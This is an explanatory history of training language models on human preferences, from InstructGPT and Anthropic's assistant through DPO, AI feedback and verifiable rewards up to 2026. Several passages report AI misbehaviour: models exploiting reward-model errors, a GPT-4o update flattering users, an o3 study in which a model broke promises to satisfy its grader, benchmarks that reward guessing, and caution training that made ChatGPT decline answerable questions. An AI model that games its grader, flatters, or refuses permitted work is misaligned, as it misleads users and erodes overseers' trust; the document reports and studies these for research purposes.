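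Toxicity depended on what the prompt asked for. These are average scores from Perspective API on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, where a higher score means more toxic text:

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

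The researchers deliberately included many toxic openings, so only the differences between models are informative. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no better without an instruction, and much worse when asked to be offensive. It followed instructions better, which explains all three results. The supervised model was often the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least, and the researchers suspected that many were very short or broken.

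InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. One test gives a model two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". The test measures how evenly the model divides its probability between the two, with 1 as a perfectly even split. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When told to be respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.796 and InstructGPT only 0.696. InstructGPT favored one sentence more strongly whether or not that sentence was the stereotypical one, so its lower score doesn't simply mean more stereotyping.

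Training on preferences may also have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging. InstructGPT also went along with false premises, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

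### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim to have taught GPT-3 human values in general. They named several groups whose views shaped the result.

The contractors were the most direct influence. Among the nineteen who answered an anonymous survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one person judged each set of outputs, so the reward model often learned one person's side of a disagreement.

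The researchers influenced the contractors' judgments by writing the instructions, answering questions about difficult cases, and hiring partly on how well applicants' rankings matched their own. To see whether the model had merely learned this group's tastes, they recruited a second group of contractors who hadn't taken the screening test or produced training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. That is reassuring, but both groups came from the same two hiring companies. The test also didn't measure how well the model would suit speakers of other languages, since at least 96% of the data was in English.

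OpenAI trained the model on prompts from its customers. For most of the project, it admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward people in those employees' networks. The contractors could see only the prompt, so they had to guess what its writer wanted and couldn't ask how the output would be used. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a customer's interests can also differ from those of the people using its product. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its site as long as possible, which those people may not want.

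Ouyang and colleagues thought no single model could suit everyone. They suggested letting different groups adapt models to their own values, but warned that a model adapted to one group could still affect people outside it.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

OpenAI hadn't trained InstructGPT to refuse harmful requests. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic worked on this in a project published in April 2022. Their workers held conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the model into abuse or into helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. The workers produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

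Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. The most helpful answer to a request to plan a robbery, for example, is also the most harmful. A reward model trained on only one goal did much worse than chance at picking the reply that was better on the other. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both, and larger ones did so better.

Asking workers to pick the worse reply made the harmlessness data less useful. Each choice steered the conversation further toward harm, so the data covered bad behavior thoroughly but contained few examples of an assistant handling a difficult request well. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply.

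Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much more freedom than OpenAI did. It let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and selected them by how well they wrote, hoping that variety would make up for less checking. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Workers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, it rated a detailed but flawed explanation of how US presidential elections work much higher than a reply admitting that the assistant didn't know. The explanation's errors included giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win; the total is 538. Researchers had written both replies themselves, so they may have been unlike the model outputs used to train the reward model.

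Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found an alignment tax only in smaller models. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on most standard tests without solved examples in the prompt, and about as well with them. They thought this was partly because larger models lose less of what they know during fine-tuning. But OpenAI saw losses in a model more than three times larger than Anthropic's largest, so size alone can't explain the difference. On HellaSwag, RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models, while RLHF without pretraining text mixed in lowered those of OpenAI's largest. The groups used different data and started reinforcement learning from different models, and either could be the reason.

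Anthropic also tested how far a language model could optimize against a reward model before the scores became misleading. It trained a separate reward model on each half of its comparisons, used the first for reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the second. Their scores agreed until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first.

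One remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the model improved, as Christiano and colleagues had done with their game-playing agents. For about five weeks, Anthropic trained new models roughly every week and had workers compare replies from the latest ones. This clearly improved the assistant. Workers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues cautioned that this preference might not hold for real tasks.

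### LaMDA

Google trained a chatbot on human judgments without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described the model, which had 137 billion parameters and learned from ratings of single replies. Workers talked to the model, and others marked whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. For a separate set of conversations, they marked whether replies broke any safety rules on a list.

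The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings, so the same model could write replies and judge them. For each turn, LaMDA wrote several candidates, discarded any it predicted to be unsafe, and sent the one with the highest score:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user writes "I love Eurovision". The reply "Me too" might get invented probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.1 for specific and 0.05 for interesting, for a total of 3.0, since sensible counts three times. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 3.9, so LaMDA would send that. The model also used these ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue in the pretraining data, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those.

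Demonstrations taught LaMDA to check facts. Workers looked up claims in its replies and corrected errors, and the model learned to write search queries and make similar corrections. In one conversation, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although he had finished most of his work before her first solo exhibitions. After searching, it replaced this claim with the fact that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement.

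Making LaMDA larger without fine-tuning made its replies more sensible and interesting but hardly safer. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, since a model that predicts its training text well will also reproduce the unsafe parts of that text. Fine-tuning improved every measure. Known sources supported 73% of the fine-tuned model's replies that made factual claims, but workers with access to the same search tools did much better.

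The team's results show that human judgments of a model's output could improve a general chatbot without reinforcement learning. The team didn't test reinforcement learning, so the results can't show whether RLHF would have worked better.

### Which OpenAI models used reinforcement learning

In its January announcement, OpenAI called RLHF its core technique for InstructGPT and said that InstructGPT models were now the default for its customers. In a footnote, it added that the models customers used had a "slightly different training method", which it would describe later.

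*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) lists how OpenAI trained the main versions:

| Model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, trained on text and code | Supervised |
| text-davinci-003 | Improved version of text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) with a reward model |

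OpenAI called the supervised method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It fine-tuned models on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. Because the scores were used only to choose which outputs to imitate, the model, unlike a reward model, learned nothing from lower-scoring ones.

OpenAI used the InstructGPT name for both supervised models and models trained with RLHF, which makes it easy to credit RLHF with abilities that customers first saw in text-davinci-002, a supervised model. Those abilities came from demonstrations, selected model outputs and a newer base model.

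### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. The company had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) described as a previously unannounced update. More than a million people used ChatGPT in under a week.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT the same way as InstructGPT, with changes to suit conversation (OpenAI, 2022). For the demonstrations, trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of a dialogue, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. For the comparisons, it picked random messages the model had written in chats with trainers, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them. It repeated the reinforcement learning stage several times with new data.

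OpenAI blamed some of ChatGPT's faults partly on this training. ChatGPT wrote too much because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough, much as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had tended to prefer longer summaries. It also sometimes gave convincing but false answers, which OpenAI said neither stage of training could easily fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could mislead the model because the best answer depends on what the model knows, which may differ from what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer correctly names a minor 19th-century bridge engineer whose name the model has never learned, imitating that answer teaches the model to give a name even when it doesn't know one.

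### Commercial and safety motives

Christiano had worked on RLHF to prepare for harder alignment problems. He took over OpenAI's language model team after Irving left for DeepMind, and after the second summarization project, some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe came to lead. When Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory, Leike took over the team and led the InstructGPT project with Lowe. The project therefore grew out of safety research, although by then it was also meant to serve OpenAI's customers.

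Lowe and Leike presented InstructGPT as the first use of OpenAI's alignment research in a product. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that working on real products showed them which alignment methods worked, and that RLHF was part of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people. They acknowledged that this approach didn't directly address problems that would arise only in such systems. In *Axios*, Leike explained the use of people's ratings by saying that developers "have to get humans in the system" to find out what humans want.

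In the same paper, the researchers calculated that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these goals conflicted. They reversed that order for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. In those evaluations, labelers were to settle close calls by asking which output they would rather get from "a customer assistant". The researchers hadn't yet decided when a model should refuse a request, and thought customers in different fields might need different rules.

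The alignment tax connected the two motives. If safer models were worse at tasks people cared about, developers would have a reason to use less safe ones, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted a method that reduced performance only slightly. Bai and colleagues went further, arguing that aligned models would be easier to use and that developers had little reason to release any others. On this view, a commercial advantage helps a safety method spread. Only safety measures that customers like have this advantage, and refusing a paying customer's request is a less obvious selling point than following instructions.

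Some safety researchers thought the commercial advantage was a danger, because more useful models would attract investment and bring dangerous abilities sooner. Christiano replied that his work on RLHF and early language models had probably brought powerful AI closer by only a few days. Critics disputed that estimate after ChatGPT's success.

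## Whether reinforcement learning was needed, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF. He argued that the method had mattered little commercially so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the most successful AI product to date.

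Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good written dialogues. He thought it succeeded because OpenAI had built it for conversation with the public instead of for developers, anyone could easily try it, and most people hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka thought good enough dialogues would have been much harder to produce. He also thought RLHF gave OpenAI finer control, especially over the controversial statements that had been a problem for earlier chatbots.

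The closest thing to a test was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had only supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which also had reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that supervised training alone didn't produce a viable product. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. He noted that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA didn't, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Someone else suggested that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but more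 to prevent bad ones.

The argument mixed up three claims: that models can learn things from comparisons that they can't learn from demonstrations, that reinforcement learning uses comparisons better than simpler methods do, and that the judgments have to come from people. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers tested them separately over the next three years.

### Whether the work made AI safer

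Christiano had supported RLHF for safety reasons. He saw it as groundwork for amplification and debate, and he argued that warnings about its eventual failures were unpersuasive while nobody had built it. These reasons didn't depend on RLHF being the best way to build a product.

The main objection to work on RLHF was that it had sped up AI development. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and had brought advanced AI perhaps 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks. He added that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out.

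Another critic argued that Christiano's work had achieved little if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped them up if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if someone else would have done it later. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behavior that looks bad but not bad behavior that looks good. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them on the judgments of deliberately weak evaluators and have better evaluators check the results.

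He conceded that the research his work was meant to prepare for hadn't worked well on GPT-3, which he considered the most convincing argument against his work. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to smaller models.

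### How imitation can teach a model to make things up

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave a different reason for using reinforcement learning, building on OpenAI's earlier warning that demonstrations can teach a model to answer when it doesn't know. In the example that The Decoder reported, a model that learned in pretraining that Star Wars is science fiction can safely train on a question about its genre. But if the model has never seen any mention of the Han Solo spin-off, training it on the correct title, "Solo", teaches it to name a film whether or not it knows one.

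Writing the answers more carefully doesn't solve this. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about films. If people write correct answers to all 100, they train the model to guess on the other 40. They could write "I don't know" for some questions, but they can't see which 40 the model doesn't know. If they pick 40 at random, about 24 will be questions it could have answered, so they will also train it to withhold things it knows.

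Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" gets 0. On questions about familiar films, the model might be right 95% of the time and average 0.9 points. On questions about unfamiliar films, it might guess right 5% of the time and average −0.9. Training then favors answering the familiar questions and declining the rest. The person or program scoring needs to know the correct answers, but not which films are familiar to the model.

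This works only if the model can internally distinguish the two kinds of question. Schulman thought language models could, at least for simple questions. He still wanted demonstrations to show a model how to express uncertainty or question a premise, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Yoav Goldberg (2023) restated Schulman's argument in an essay and called it the core reason for using reinforcement learning. He had been unimpressed by the more common argument, that training on demonstrations penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently, because supervised training worked well in practice. He found a result from learning theory more persuasive. If a careless teacher only gives examples, they can leave out an important one and the student may settle on a wrong rule, but a student who can propose answers and hear which are wrong will eventually find the mistake.

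A popular shortcut at the time was to fine-tune small models on ChatGPT's answers. Goldberg and Schulman both predicted that this would often train the small models to guess, because they knew fewer facts than ChatGPT and many of the answers would include facts they didn't know.

The argument is strong, but it supports a broader set of methods than RLHF. Goldberg used "reinforcement learning" for any method in which something outside the model scores its answers. Supervised training can also use information about what the model knows. A developer could ask the model each question several times, see which ones it gets wrong, and write "I don't know" as the demonstration for those.

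Human comparisons don't supply the scores in the film example either. Schulman pointed out that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but did not effectively signal how much better it was. Labelers also often lacked the information to check a claim, so they rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". One false sentence is also easy to miss in a long, mostly true answer.

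### Why later training can still reward guessing

By 2025, every major chatbot had gone through some form of reinforcement learning, but chatbots still made things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

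Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, traced part of the problem to pretraining. They proved that a model trained to match its text closely will make some errors even if that text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. On an even mix of valid statements and errors, this classifier will misjudge some, and the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

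Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose among models using tests that discourage it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses on those 30, gets 3 right, and scores 73 despite making 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing some made-up facts.

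Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question and deduct points for mistakes:

right answer: 1 point; "I don't know": 0; wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it will average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points. One that is 80% sure would average −1 point by answering, so it should decline. Under this rule, the guessing model in the example would score −170, and the cautious one would still score 70.

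Kalai and colleagues wanted developers to add these penalties to the tests they already compete on, because a few extra tests for made-up facts would matter little by comparison. They didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it guessed less. Their analysis still qualifies Schulman's argument, because reinforcement learning can teach a model when to decline only if declining sometimes earns more than guessing.

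### A thousand demonstrations

The best-known evidence for Christiano's side came from the LIMA project in May 2023. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the hypothesis was right, a small number of good demonstrations should be enough.

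They took LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples without comparisons or reinforcement learning:

| Source of demonstrations | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 |
| wikiHow | 200 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 |

The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers then gave LIMA and several other models 300 new prompts, and crowdworkers compared the answers:

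| Opponent | LIMA better or equal | Opponent better |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |

Two of these opponents, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, had gone through RLHF. LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 is impressive for a model trained on so little data, but the two had different base models, so the test can't show which training method was better. The researchers didn't try RLHF on LLaMA. Their fairest test was against the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which LIMA usually beat. That result supports choosing demonstrations carefully, but it doesn't show that demonstrations work better than human preference comparisons.

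In experiments with a smaller LLaMA model, the quality of the training answers also mattered more than their number. ChatGPT scored the model's responses on a six-point scale. Training on 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve the scores, while filtering the answers for quality and style raised the scores by half a point.

LIMA was less reliable than a commercial chatbot. In 6 out of 10 test conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 sample dialogues to its training cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, which supports the idea that the base model could already hold a conversation. Safety was harder to fix with a few examples. The training set included 13 careful responses to harmful requests, but LIMA still responded unsafely to 4 of 10 malicious prompts. When someone wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog without being found out,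 it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

People may also have preferred LIMA's style without checking its content. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the LIMA examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems. GPT-4o judged their answers to math questions and more often preferred those of the LIMA-trained model, although many were wrong and the math-trained model was much more accurate. LIMA's results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can quickly learn to sound like a good assistant than that its answers are right.

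### Why the Llama 2 team changed its mind

Two months later, Meta released Llama 2 and a chat version trained with both methods. *Llama 2* (2023) says that many of the researchers preferred demonstrations at the start of the project, because each one gives a model more information than a comparison and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. By the end, they considered RLHF highly effective, particularly for its cost.

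Meta's Llama 2 team agreed with Zhou and colleagues that a small set of high-quality demonstrations could be enough. They set aside millions of demonstrations from other sources, got better results from a smaller number they commissioned, and stopped at 27,540. They then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's own and found that the model's were often as good. Because the model could already write such answers, they shifted more of their effort from commissioning demonstrations to having people compare model answers, and eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons.

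The team gave two reasons why comparisons helped. First, writers' answers vary in quality, and a model trained on them learns to imitate the worst along with the best, as Stiennon and colleagues had argued against relying on likelihood. Second, demonstrations limit a model to what the best writers can do, but people can judge writing that is better than what they could produce themselves. Labelers also marked how much better the preferred answer was, and the reward model was trained to separate the two scores more widely when the difference was large, which partly addressed Schulman's complaint about comparisons.

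The chat model improved through five rounds of RLHF. By the third, Meta's reward models scored its answers above ChatGPT's more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. But when people compared the largest final model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, they preferred Meta's model 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest a tie. The prompts included no coding or reasoning problems.

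For most of the Llama 2 project, Meta's RLHF was closer to imitation than the name suggests. Until the fourth round, the team used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if it were a demonstration. Meta added PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, only after that. Llama 2 is therefore better evidence for the value of human comparisons than for the value of reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

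The LIMA and Llama 2 results are compatible. A thousand good demonstrations can turn a base model into a decent assistant, and comparisons can then improve it further. For example, labelers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version about 73% of the time. None of these projects spent the same amount of money on demonstrations and comparisons to see which helped more. Christiano's claim that good dialogues could have made ChatGPT about as popular remains plausible, since the public might not have noticed the difference, but there is now good evidence that comparisons bring some further improvement.

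### Comparisons without the reinforcement learning loop

RLHF is complicated to run because the language model has to keep writing new answers for a reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues removed this step in 2023 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on human comparisons of answers.

DPO relies on a mathematical property of the RLHF objective. For any reward model, the language model that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

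p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the starting model, r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. In other words, the best model takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

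r(x, y) = β × log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to calculate, because it involves every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))]))

Training adjusts the language model until this formula predicts the labelers' choices well. Suppose labelers preferred A. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the formula gives a 50% chance that a labeler would choose A, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, then with β set to 1 the formula gives 80%, and the loss falls to about 0.22. With β at 0.1, the same changes would raise the prediction only to 53%, so the model's probabilities would have to change much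 more to fit the labelers' choices equally well.

DPO still uses the comparisons, including their information about worse answers, but needs no reinforcement learning. If it had matched RLHF in every case, the second claim would have been false.

### When the loop still helps

In theory, DPO should work as well as reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods reach the same result under ideal conditions, provided the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that DPO uses, so it can lose information about what people want but can't add any.

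In practice, methods that generate new answers during training usually did better than those that don't. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They trained an offline and an online version, both with DPO so that a difference in algorithm couldn't explain the result. The offline version trained on the human comparisons alone. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison to train on.

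The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline version's. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the comparisons. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO also improved the summaries, without new human data.

They then tested possible explanations:

- **More training.** A second pass of offline DPO over the same comparisons didn't close the gap.
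- **More examples.** Nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training barely improved the results.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** Online training still helped when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.

Swamy and colleagues also doubted the oldest argument for training a model on its own output, that the model learns to recover from its mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues had made a version of this argument in 2015, under the name "exposure bias". Swamy and colleagues pointed out that a language model ordinarily can't delete a bad word, so it's unclear what recovery would mean.

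They favored the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognize than to write. If so, the reward model has the simpler task and needs fewer comparisons to learn it. Reinforcement learning then searches for a language model that scores well by this simple standard. With DPO, the language model has to learn to write good summaries directly from the comparisons, and many ways of writing would fit those comparisons without being good.

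If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and online training raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also tried replacing the preferences with ROUGE scores, which measure overlap with a particular human summary. Judging well would require knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

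The evidence is good for summarization, but the experiments covered only that kind of task and relied on an AI judge. The researchers said only that they had found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They expected a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, but hadn't tested any. Their online method didn't use PPO, so the benefit came from having a model write new answers and a reward model score them. Llama 2's rejection sampling also included this step. Christiano was therefore partly right that simpler methods could replace reinforcement learning, as long as they kept it.

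### Judgments from AI models

By the time of Schulman's talk, labelers were struggling to keep up with the models they judged, and he expected AI models to take over some of the work. Anthropic had already tried this in *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022). As *Llama 2* describes the method, the model criticizes and revises its own answers, and these revisions replace human-written demonstrations. A model then ranks answers in place of human labelers, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Zhou and colleagues listed Claude as trained this way, and it did better against LIMA than Bard or text-davinci-003 did.

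Whether an AI model can replace a labeler depends partly on how often it agrees with people. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 pairs of answers, giving half a point when only one of two judges called a tie. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 78% of the time and with GPT-4 79% of the time. By this small test, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person.

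GPT-4 did less well on a harder test, matching Meta's labelers on 58.6% of their helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The reward model that Meta had trained on such comparisons matched them on 63.2%. Many of the pairs were nearly equal in quality, and on pairs the labelers had marked as significantly different, Meta's model reached 80.7%. So in 2023, a company that wanted a model to reflect its own labelers' standards still gained something by collecting their comparisons.

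For training, AI judgments can nevertheless be at least as useful as human ones. In Ivison and colleagues' 2024 comparison of preference datasets, the one labeled by an AI model produced the best average results, ahead of Anthropic's human comparisons. But people still shaped those judgments indirectly. GPT-4, for example, had gone through RLHF, so a model trained on its choices also learns from the human feedback used to train GPT-4.

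### Answers that a program can check

For tasks such as math and coding, a program can often check the answer, so people don't have to rate it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries a problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If 2 of 8 attempts reach the right answer, the model learns from those 2 even if nobody has written out a solution.

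Swamy and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as reasoning models that developers trained with reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. Both models write out their working before they answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 ten times in a row. Kalai and colleagues gave R1 the same question, and it spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

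These models are the strongest evidence for reinforcement learning itself, but little of that evidence comes from training on human preferences. A confident tone doesn't raise the score a checker gives, but the checker can still encourage guessing if it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues blamed this scoring rule for made-up facts.

In 2023, Goldberg proposed an intermediate method for questions that have a known answer but many ways to word it. People write reference answers, the model writes its own, and a second model checks whether the two mean the same thing. This requires human demonstrations but no human comparisons, and the demonstrations are used to check the model's answers rather than as text to imitate.

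### What people still judge in 2026

Human comparisons are now a smaller part of a larger process. In a 2026 outline of post-training, Lambert lists instruction tuning, preference tuning (including RLHF) and RLVR for tasks with checkable answers. He says preferences are still needed because people can easily judge many things they can't write down as an exact reward, such as whether an assistant has understood what someone wanted. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human goals.

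Outsiders can't easily tell how much human judgment goes into a particular commercial model. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer (2026), Almeida argued that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, still behaves like a product of RLHF, and that a system trained purely on checkable rewards would behave differently. The argument was about what the two methods reward and, according to the summary, doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the assistant.

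Training still depends most clearly on human comparisons for the kind of work OpenAI's customers wanted in 2021, such as stories, advice and conversation. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. An AI judge can rate the letter, but developers need people's choices to find out whether its ratings are any good. Those choices are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, although training on them can teach a model to flatter.

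## Putting human preferences into pretraining, 2023 to 2026

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably too eager to please. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery and released the update.

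Another fault, reward-seeking, grew during reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from one training run and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

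That run trained o3 for ability, without safety training, so the result isn't evidence against human preferences in particular. But a reward model is also a grader, and a language model could learn to aim for high scores from it in the same way.

Better rewards might fix both faults without any change to pretraining. The researchers who returned to pretraining complained more broadly that developers first teach a model to write bad text and then spend effort getting it to stop.

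### Marking bad text instead of removing it

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues argued that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate the insults, falsehoods and bad code in its data. Large models are slow to forget their training data, so later training may only partly undo that imitation. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites later evidence for this concern, including experiments in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmful examples overcame a model's safety training.

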